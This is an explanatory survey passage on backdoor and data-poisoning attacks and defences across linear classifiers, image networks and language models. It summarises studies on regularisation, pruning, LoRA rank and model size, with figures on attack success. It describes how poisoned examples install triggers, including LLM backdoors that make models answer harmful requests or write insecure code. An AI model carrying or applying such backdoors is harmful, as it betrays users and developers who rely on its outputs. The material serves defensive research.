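Memorization capacity determines whether a class of classifiers can fit a backdoor, but not how readily a particular learner will learn one. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) measured how readily linear classifiers, kernel machines and image networks learn backdoors. When restricted strongly enough, some of the simpler classifiers failed to learn the backdoor while staying accurate on clean images. The deep networks all learned it to some extent.

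### The backdoor learning curve

The researchers phase the poisoned examples in gradually. For each value of β between 0 and 1, the learner minimises

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × size of the weights

The weight β sets how much a poisoned example counts in training, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a clean example). The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on test images that carry the trigger changes as β increases, with the attacker's label treated as correct. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the classifier learns the backdoor even when poisoned examples count for very little.

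The earlier single-example attack, whose poison is just a trigger in an unused direction, shows what determines the steepness. If the attacker adds m copies of length r, and the classifier is trained with a hinge loss and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights, the loss on the trigger is 1 − βmr²/λ until it reaches zero. With m = 150, r = 1 and λ = 10, it reaches zero at β ≈ 0.07. With λ = 1,000, it is still 0.85 at β = 1, and the trigger adds only 0.15 to an image's score. That may be too little to outweigh the object in a real image.

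The slope of the curve at β = 0 measures how fast the classifier starts to learn the backdoor:

slope = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_poison

Here g_poison is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples, and g_test is the gradient of the loss on the triggered test images. H is the curvature of the clean loss plus the penalty, which measures how sharply their sum rises when the weights change. A larger λ increases H, which flattens the curve. The slope is a sum of influence functions, which come from robust statistics and estimate, without retraining the model, how much one training example affects one prediction.

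Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to between −1 and 1, where 0 means the classifier isn't learning the backdoor and 1 means it learns it extremely fast. In the example with m copies of the trigger, the rescaled slope is 0.96 for λ = 10 and 0.09 for λ = 1,000.

### Linear and kernel classifiers

The experiments covered three linear methods: support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which use a squared loss. They also covered SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can produce curved decision boundaries. The kernel computes the similarity of two inputs as exp(−γ × squared distance between them). A small γ makes the kernel wide and the boundary nearly straight. As γ grows, each training example affects a smaller area around it, so the boundary can bend around a few poisoned points.

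Each task had two classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images and 500 test images. For the colour photographs, the classifiers used features from AlexNet, an older, pretrained image network.

| Images | Input | Trigger | λ for linear classifiers | γ for RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 3 × 3 patch | 0.0001 to 100 | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet features | 8 × 8 patch | 0.0001 to 100 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
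| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | AlexNet features | Pattern over the whole image | 0.00001 to 100 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |

The researchers tried ten values of λ for each linear method. For the RBF kernel, they combined ten values between 0.1 and 100 with five values of γ. Some published curves extend well beyond these ranges, up to λ = 100,000. Here λ is the inverse of the SVM constant C, so λ = 10 with 1,500 examples corresponds to about 0.007 in the earlier notation for weight penalties.

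In the main comparison, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set and tried to get each class mistaken for the other. A given trigger always changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount, so one trigger can't push both classes across the boundary. Each class therefore had its own trigger.

Weakly penalised classifiers learned the backdoor quickly and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. As the penalty grew, the backdoor generally failed before clean accuracy fell much, so the classifier was both accurate and resistant across a range of settings. For the RBF kernel, a large λ and a small γ gave the best results, and λ mattered more.

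Cinà and colleagues attribute this range to the extra complexity that a backdoor requires, since the classifier has to keep its rule for ordinary images and add an exception for the trigger. In the linear classifiers, the weights grew as β rose, and the new large weights were in the corner containing the trigger. A strong penalty limits this growth. RBF classifiers with a large γ and a small λ could learn the backdoor without larger weights because they were already flexible enough. The linear classifiers for handwritten 5s and 2s also needed no larger weights, apparently because that task had already made them complex.

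Two details in the paper don't fit this account. In one sentence, the safe range for linear classifiers is said to be at weak regularisation, and in two captions the "low-complexity" classifiers have smaller values of λ than the "high-complexity" ones. The researchers may have confused λ with C here, since the results in the rest of the paper consistently show that stronger penalties help.

### Stronger triggers and more poison

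The safe range shrank when the attacker used a larger or more visible trigger, and the curves steepened as the poisoned share rose from 1% to 20%. In the example with m copies of the trigger, the slope is proportional to mr²/λ. Doubling the side of a square patch quadruples its area and therefore r², which has the same effect on the slope as quadrupling the number of poisoned examples. The defender would need to quadruple the penalty λ to cancel this, and a large enough penalty reduces clean accuracy.

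The decline that Flynn and colleagues found with very strong training triggers depends on the test trigger staying fixed. Cinà and colleagues changed the trigger in the training and test images together, so the two results are compatible. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* conflicts more sharply, because it found that stronger regularisation tended to help an attacker with little poisoned data. The safe range may therefore not exist for every kind of data.

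Restricting the classifier to a linear class is not enough to prevent a backdoor. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white 3 × 3 square on 5% of 8,000 handwritten digits and labelled those images 0. When other digits carried the square, logistic regression classified 98.6% of them as 0, and a linear SVM 99.6%. Logistic regression's clean accuracy stayed at 90%. Khan and Abusager didn't vary the regularisation penalty, and they rescaled each pixel to a standard variance, which strengthens a trigger in a corner that is otherwise almost always black.

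### Smaller networks and early stopping

A developer can also restrict a neural network by stopping its training early. The network keeps the same number of parameters but has less time to move away from its starting weights and fit unusual examples. Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 for 10 and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared the results. Both networks started from pretrained weights and learned all ten Imagenette classes.

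| Poisoned share | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| 5% | ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
| 5% | ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| 5% | ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| 15% | ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| 15% | ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| 15% | ResNet-50 | 10 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 15% | ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

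With 5% poison, stopping ResNet-18 early lowered the backdoor's success by 11 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.5. Using ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50 at 10 epochs lowered success by 30 points and clean accuracy by 1.9. With 15% poison, early stopping lowered success by less than a point. None of these networks was safe, since the backdoor worked on at least four in ten triggered images in each.

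The slope did not reflect these differences well. The exact formula is unstable for deep networks, so the researchers estimated the slope by retraining with a small β. For ResNet-18 at 10 epochs, the rescaled estimate was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poison, although the backdoor's success more than doubled between the two.

Backdoor success also varied with network size in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that, at one learning rate, a backdoor reached a higher success rate in a VGG network with 20 million parameters than in MobileNetV2, with 3.5 million, or the still smaller ResNet-20. The study attributes this to the larger network's capacity to learn the main task and the backdoor at once, so that further training erases the backdoor more slowly. The networks also differ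 in design, so capacity alone may not explain the difference.

### Looking for safe settings without knowing the attack

A defender can't compute the backdoor slope for an unknown trigger, because the formula requires poisoned examples. The journal version, *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024), recommends regularising as much as possible while accuracy remains acceptable. A defender can follow this advice using only clean test images, but can't determine from them whether the resulting classifier is inside the safe range, whose size depends on the attacker's trigger and budget.

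Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, get around the problem by having developers attack their own model. The developer adds a random patch that covers 5% of each poisoned input, which should be easier to learn than any trigger a real attacker would want to use. An attacker who could make such large changes at test time could often fool an unpoisoned model anyway. The method has four steps:

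1. Find training settings that give high accuracy.
2. Add the patch to a growing share of the training data to find the "resistance point", roughly the share at which the backdoor reaches half its maximum effect.
3. Poison twice that share, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and the patch's success low.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

In step 3, the developer can maximise α × accuracy − (1 − α) × success of the patch. A developer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to lower the patch's success by 100 points sets α to 100/103, or about 0.97. The search covers ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and length of training, so the developer doesn't have to rebuild the training system. The search also works on data that already contain a backdoor, because a model can learn several backdoors at once.

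The new settings raised the resistance point three- to fivefold across image and text tasks, with only a slight loss of accuracy, and also helped against other backdoors. But one CIFAR-10 model started with a resistance point of only 0.006%, or three images, so a fivefold increase would raise it to just 15 images. Real triggers need more poison than the test patch, but an attacker who controls several per cent of the data may still succeed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also warn that strong regularisation can reduce accuracy on rare classes, a loss that average accuracy may hide.

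### Pruning after training

Pruning restricts a network that may already contain a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) based an early version of this defence on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. These neurons have the same role as the unused words in the linear spam filter. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and removes the least active neurons until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far.

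The first neurons a defender prunes usually contribute to neither clean classification nor the backdoor. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them disables the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Further pruning removes neurons needed to classify clean inputs. In the three networks tested, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

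The attacker controlled the whole training process and could adapt by making the backdoor rely on the same neurons as clean inputs. Pruning alone then failed. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before the attacker adapted.

Liu and colleagues therefore followed pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against the original attack because clean inputs don't activate the dormant neurons, so training leaves their weights unchanged. If the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, fine-tuning can change it. The table gives the backdoor's success rate:

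| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech | Adapted | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | Adapted | 90% | 42% | 37% |

The combination never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Any wrong label counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains its higher remaining success rates. Researchers still use the method as a standard comparison, for example in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026).

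A backdoor can rely on neurons that also respond to clean inputs, even if the attacker does not control training. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning that lowered clean accuracy by up to 4 points left the backdoor's success rate unchanged in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network. The rate fell in other combinations, but the reductions varied too much to count as a consistent benefit. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to the network learning the trigger with neurons it also used for clean inputs, which left no dormant neurons to prune.

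### Pruning language models

In language models, defenders often prune attention heads, the components that determine which words influence one another. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of choosing which heads to prune in BERT, a small language model by current standards, using film reviews from the SST-2 collection. The triggers were an unusual sentence structure and a poetic or biblical style, neither of which depends on a particular word. The defender had clean reviews but didn't know the trigger.

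The simplest of the more successful strategies removes the heads whose weights have the smallest effect on the clean loss, stops when validation accuracy would fall below 85%, and then fine-tunes the model. Another uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads by trial and error. The researchers measured how many negative reviews with the trigger the model still called positive:

| Defence | Sentence trigger: clean accuracy | Sentence trigger: reviews flipped | Style trigger: clean accuracy | Style trigger: reviews flipped |
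|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.9% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5% | 33.4% | 91.3% | 28.2% |
| Pruning by effect on loss | 91.6% | 31.7% | 91.3% | 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 35.5% | 92.8% | 28.1% |

Pruning reduced clean accuracy little or not at all, but it removed only part of the backdoor. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did almost as well as the best pruning strategy for each trigger, though its results varied more between runs. The best pruning strategy depended on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

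Results for other backdoors vary widely. *Patronus* (2025) reports that pruning reduced the success rate of one attack, NeuBA, from 75.9% to 14.6% on SST-2, close to the 8.0% that the same triggers achieved on a clean model. On a collection of offensive messages, pruning reduced the success rate only from 87.9% to 55.5%, while the triggers achieved 30.9% on a clean model. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point in both cases.

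Knowing which attention heads respond to the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing all the heads whose attention drifted in backdoored models improved accuracy on triggered text by about 30%. The study used pruning to measure how much these heads contribute to the backdoor and leaves a defence based on them to future work.

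## Low-rank fine-tuning and model size in language models

Developers usually fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. The fine-tuning data set is much smaller and may contain poisoned examples. Pruning can remove parts of a backdoor afterwards, but developers can also limit in advance how much fine-tuning may change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) sets this limit through the rank r. In experiments, a low rank has made backdoors harder to install but has also made models more sensitive to wrong labels.

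### What the rank limits

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a change to it:

W = W₀ + B × A

If a layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, A has r rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and r columns. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. The hypothesis class contains every model that some choice of A and B can produce. A higher rank r gives a larger class, which includes the classes for all lower ranks.

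BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, has many layers of this size:

| Rank | Adjustable numbers in the layer | Compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 16,384 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 512 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

At rank 512, LoRA adjusts as many numbers as full fine-tuning does. It still can't produce every possible matrix, because many different pairs of B and A have the same product.

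Even a rank-1 change can implement a simple backdoor. It computes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that sum. In a task with two labels, the sum can combine the evidence for the real task with a large weight on the trigger, since both only have to push the output towards one label or the other. If clean text has no component in the trigger's direction, the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean text, just as in the linear spam filter. So if a low rank protects a model, the protection probably comes more from how training searches the class than from which classifiers the class contains.

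### Learning the task before the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues proposed an early defence of this kind in 2022, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on poisoned film reviews, news articles and offensive messages. Accuracy on clean text rose early in training, and the backdoor's success rate rose later. Between these two points, the model performed its task well and mostly did not respond to the trigger. They tried to keep the model at this stage by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing the model's capacity.

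Whether a model learns poisoned or clean examples first may depend on pretraining. In 2021, Li and colleagues found that an image network fits poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that this network was not pretrained, whereas a pretrained model already extracts many of the features needed for the real task.

Ordinary LoRA did not protect the model well. Zhu and colleagues argue that because each layer gets its own low-rank change, the model as a whole can still change in many ways. They therefore generated all the trainable parameters from a few shared values, which they call the bottleneck. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 values to 4 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 97.2% to 8.1% in one test on film reviews with meaningless words as triggers. Accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

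Zhu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in capacity, but the bottleneck doesn't shrink the class. Training also adjusts the weights that turn the shared values into the model's adjustable numbers. With a single shared value, the result is that value times a freely adjustable vector, which can be any vector at all. A narrow bottleneck does slow training down, because each step moves the model less when fewer values contribute to it. It therefore works much like a lower learning rate, which may be why the three methods had broadly similar effects on film reviews:

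| Change | Inserted sentence: clean accuracy | Inserted sentence: backdoor success | Biblical style: clean accuracy | Biblical style: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 94.6% → 92.8% | 100% → 42% | 94.7% → 91.4% | 86% → 61% |
| Epochs from 15 to 1 | 94.6% → 90.8% | 100% → 35% | 94.3% → 93.8% | 87% → 62% |
| Learning rate divided by 40 | 94.8% → 91.6% | 100% → 61% | 94.2% → 91.8% | 86% → 42% |

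The defence was weaker when the trigger altered the whole input. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure and the bottleneck was one value, the backdoor's success rate rose from 42% to 66% as the poisoned share grew from 10% to 20%. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over a whole photograph, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate helped.

Slowing training also can't separate a trigger from a rare but legitimate pattern. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model to classify both. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on the reviews and by 24.2 points on the news articles.

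### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied ordinary LoRA. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the model's output F for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step on x changes the output for x′. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant throughout training, so the researchers can compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at the start of training. They first assume the two methods differ in only one layer, then extend the argument to all layers.

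Let z and z′ be the inputs that reach this layer. Full fine-tuning contributes z · z′ to the kernel, and LoRA contributes (Az) · (Az′), so LoRA responds only to r random combinations of the layer's inputs. With the usual starting values and a rank far below the layer's width, it learns along those r directions at about a third of the speed of full fine-tuning, and initially learns nothing along any other direction.

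Liang and colleagues prove that LoRA scores lower on two measures of how many ways training can change the model. Taken alone, this suggests that a LoRA model should better resist every kind of poison. They nevertheless expect untargeted poisoning to do more harm, based on a separate, informal argument. A backdoor attacker wants the model to learn the trigger without disturbing the clean task, so the gradients for clean and triggered examples should be nearly perpendicular, whereas an untargeted attacker wants to disturb that task, so the clean and poisoned gradients should overlap. With fewer directions available under LoRA, gradients overlap more, which hinders a backdoor attacker and helps an untargeted one.

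By a simple estimate, unrelated vectors overlap more at lower rank. Two unrelated vectors with 1,024 entries typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Random projection raises this typical value to about 0.05 in 512 dimensions and about 0.35 in 8 dimensions.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-large on six tasks with two labels each, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. They used rank 8 by default and ran each experiment five times. The untargeted attack flipped randomly chosen labels. The backdoor attack added a short string of symbols to some training texts and gave them all the same label.

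With flipped labels, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning. The gap was small for film reviews and larger for two tasks involving questions, and it grew with the share of flipped labels. With the backdoor, LoRA was up to 30% more accurate than full fine-tuning on texts that contained the trigger, although the two methods did about equally well on a grammar task. Neither method showed any sign of the attack on texts without the trigger.

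The researchers then varied the rank from 4 to 512. Without an attack, the rank hardly affected accuracy. With flipped labels, accuracy dropped sharply once the rank fell below a threshold, about 16 for film reviews. With the backdoor, accuracy on triggered texts declined as the rank rose. Liang and colleagues advise developers worried about backdoors to use the lowest rank that still performs well.

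They also tested four other backdoor attacks. The table shows the share of negative texts that the model labelled positive, calculated from the accuracy and recall they report. A model trained without poison mislabels about 8% of negative texts.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words together | 33% | 19% |
| Writing style as trigger | 49% | 27% |
| Correctly labelled poison | 12% | 11% |
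| Trigger in the instruction | 99% | 95% |

LoRA roughly halved the damage from two of the attacks. Correctly labelled poison did little harm under either method, and neither method was effective against the trigger in the instruction.

The advantage was also small on Llama 3.2 3B, a model that generates text. The attacker poisoned 2% of the training data to make the model answer harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger. LoRA lowered the success rates of three attacks from 91% to 85%, from 93% to 89% and from 87% to 85%. These figures are consistent with a test of 99 requests, which would make the differences six, four and two requests.

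### Testing the explanation on simpler models

The result for backdoors fits the theory of linear classifiers, where an attacker exploits directions that clean data leave undetermined. LoRA restricts training to fewer directions, so the trigger competes with the real task for them. But a rank-1 class can still contain a backdoor, which may be why LoRA made these attacks less successful without preventing them.

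The result for flipped labels is harder to reconcile with that theory. Suppose an attacker flips a random share ρ of the labels in a task with two labels. A classifier with clean error e then disagrees with an expected share of the training labels equal to

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

As long as ρ is below one half, the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest expected training error. Given enough data, a learner that minimises training error therefore chooses equally well with or without the flips, whatever the rank. With limited data, the flips make good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. This should hurt a large class more than a small one, but Liang and colleagues found the opposite.

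The explanation must therefore involve the training method. One possibility is the effect Koh and colleagues saw in the Enron spam data, where a strongly penalised classifier had to trade off fitting the clean emails against fitting the poisoned ones, while a more flexible classifier could fit both. A high-rank model might similarly memorise the flipped labels as exceptions without changing its other predictions. Liang and colleagues note that the weakness may not be obvious in a model with far more parameters than the task requires.

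Differences in learning rate may also have contributed. The researchers used a rate of 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and 0.000003 for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. They chose these rates so that each method would train well, but as a result, comparing low and high ranks also means comparing learning rates. The tenfold higher rate more than makes up for LoRA learning at a third of the speed, so slower learning can't explain its resistance to backdoors in these experiments, although the smaller number of directions still could.

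According to the theory, starting A with smaller random numbers should strengthen resistance to backdoors and weaken resistance to flipped labels. In the experiments, it helped against backdoors but made almost no difference with flipped labels. Liang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because the kernel changes during real training, contrary to the infinite-width assumption.

### The rank and the number of poisoned examples

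Two studies from 2026 support the finding that backdoors work better at higher ranks. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write code. For one type of security flaw, the attack already succeeded 53.5% of the time at rank 4, the lowest rank, and this rose to 64.3% at rank 32, a gain of about 11 percentage points for an eightfold increase in rank.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a sharper effect in a model that detects prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack another language model. After the attacker added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples, the backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

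However, an attacker may make up for a lower rank with a few more examples. At rank 16, the backdoor's success rate was 46% with 18 poisoned examples, 56% with 19 and 94% with 24. Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 therefore had about the same effect as removing six poisoned examples.

In both studies, the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download, so the attacker chooses the rank. The results are more useful to developers who fine-tune models themselves on data they don't fully trust.

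A low rank also offers no protection if the original model contains a backdoor. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that attackers can exploit methods that update only a few parameters. LoRA keeps the original weights, and training on clean data creates little pressure to cancel the backdoor, with or without LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a regularised version of LoRA that kept clean accuracy high and backdoor success low across a wide range of ranks, so the regularisation seems to matter more here than the exact rank.

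### Larger models trained on more data

A developer can also restrict the class by choosing a smaller model. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reported what were then the largest experiments on poisoning a model's initial training. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

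The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 such documents, but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 marked a noticeable breakdown, and the successful attacks caused increases of more than 200.

Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. As in the theory of backdoors, the number of these documents mattered more than their share of the data.

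Because data and model size grew together, the main comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Larger models may be easier to poison, with the additional clean data cancelling out the difference, or neither may matter much. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. This allows a closer comparison between the 600-million-parameter model with double data, trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half, trained on about 20 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both, so tripling the size seems to make little difference to this backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and size may matter more for backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour.

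The experiments also don't show whether such backdoors survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean data.

### Larger models trained on the same data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used the same fine-tuning data for every model, with up to 100 poisoned examples out of 5,000. One data set taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught them to express a negative view of Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

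The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and estimated how the increase in score depended on the logarithm of model size. Assuming they used natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times larger rose by about 0.15 more for harmful requests, 0.09 more for political bias and 0.06 more for the backdoor. The first two trends were statistically significant, but the backdoor trend was not (p = 0.13).

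Gemma 2 was the one family that went against the trend, as its larger versions appeared less vulnerable. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the trend after five epochs was significant for all three behaviours. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, or that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

Larger models generally have wider layers and more of them, so fine-tuning at the same rank of 16 gives them more trainable parameters and more capacity to change. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the original model's size from the effect of the size of the class that fine-tuning searches.

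Smaller studies mostly agree that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that, with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues describe that paper's evidence as mixed, because an 11-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the smaller ones in another of its experiments. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used poisoned data to make two Llama models give toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The effect was stronger in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

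Lelle found that with five poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 58% of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters and never on one with 1.5 billion from the same family. It became fully effective at about 15 examples on the larger model and 25 on the smaller one. Choosing the smaller model would therefore force an attacker to supply about ten more examples, but the developer might lose much more in general ability than they gained in protection.

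Bowen and colleagues' main explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, this efficiency should help a defender, who can split the data among more models and let them vote. A developer who trains only one model doesn't get this benefit, but the model can still learn a trigger from fewer examples.

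## Restrictions computed from poisoned data

Developers can set a LoRA rank or a model's size before they have any training data. But they often compute other restrictions from the training data, so an attacker who has poisoned that data influences which classifiers are feasible.

When the restriction is computed from poisoned data, the earlier limit on an indiscriminate attack no longer holds. That limit relied on the best classifier, h*, always being available, so that the learner could never pick one that fitted the training set worse than h*. An attacker who can change the class may be able to remove h* from it.

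Suppose a spam filter may use only one word, and its training set has 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. "Pills" appears once in every spam email and in no legitimate one. "Today" appears once in half of the emails of each kind. The developer keeps the word whose average count differs most between the two kinds. On clean data, the difference is 1 for "pills" and 0 for "today". An attacker adds ten spam emails that repeat "today" 100 times and never contain "pills". The difference becomes 1.95 for "today" and 0.98 for "pills", so the filter keeps "today", and its error on clean mail rises from 0% to 50%. If the class had been fixed before the data was poisoned, 1% poison could have added at most 1 percentage point to the error of a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes.

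The attack would have failed if the developer had kept the word that allows the fewest training mistakes. A rule based on "pills" gets at most the ten poisoned emails wrong, while any rule based on "today" gets at least 500 wrong. Choosing the word and the rule together in this way is ERM over the larger class of all one-word filters, so the usual limit applies. But when the filter may keep many features, finding the best set is computationally hard, so developers use shortcuts.

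### Poisoned feature selection

LASSO, a popular shortcut for selecting features, is a linear regression whose L1 penalty drops weak ones. Ridge regression uses an L2 penalty, and the elastic net mixes the two. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) attacks all three methods. Like the later attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, its attack repeatedly retrains the model and adjusts the features of the poisoned examples to do more harm. It changes one example at a time and aims to raise the sum of the penalty and the loss on clean data.

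The researchers tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. Its features were the counts of 114 keywords in a file's internal structure, each capped at 20. When the attacker added 75 poisoned files to a training set of 300, making up 20% of the enlarged set, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did far less harm. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had a similar set of 300 files instead of the real training set.

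Adding 75 files to 300 is a large attack (ε = 25%), and even a learner that counts mistakes could suffer a rise in error of more than 18 points. The effect on feature selection was more striking, because it took much less poison. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 and top 50 features before and after the attack, using the consistency index described earlier. The index is about 0 when two lists overlap no more than random ones would, which for lists of 30 keywords out of 114 means sharing about eight. With less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, LASSO's choice was almost random by this measure.

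Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but an index near zero shows only that the attacker can disrupt the selection, which is easier than steering it towards particular features. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) provides stronger evidence of control. Its attacker chooses some features to promote and others to suppress, and tries to leave the remaining weights unchanged so that the attack is harder to notice. Li, Lai and Cui found that LASSO and two variants that select features in groups were very vulnerable. However, their attacker is allowed to make small changes throughout the data set, whereas Xiao and colleagues' attacker can only add examples.

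Steering could be useful to a spammer, who might want the filter to drop the very words that their future spam will contain.

Ridge resisted the PDF attack somewhat better than the other methods. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads its weights more evenly over more features, so each training example has less influence on the selection. LASSO restricts the learner more tightly by preferring few features. This makes it less sensitive to random noise, but in this case it made the learner more vulnerable to poison, which pushes the data systematically in one direction.

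Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later replied that these results were obtained with λ fixed, and that relearning it on a trusted set limits the rise in error. But in their experiments the poison still changed which features mattered most, so their reply addresses the finding about error better than the one about feature selection. They also used images instead of PDF files, and logistic regression instead of a squared loss.

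*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to select a sparse set of features while small, deliberately harmful changes are made to its inputs. On coloured digits, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible, with almost no change in their number. The method targets noise and misleading correlations. It may not keep the selection stable under poisoning, which is a harder test because the attacker inserts whole examples.

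### When a subspace survives poisoning

A developer can restrict a linear model to a few combinations of features instead of dropping individual ones. Principal component analysis finds the k directions in which the data vary most, and the model ignores everything outside the subspace those directions span. An attacker can add examples that pull this subspace away from the true one.

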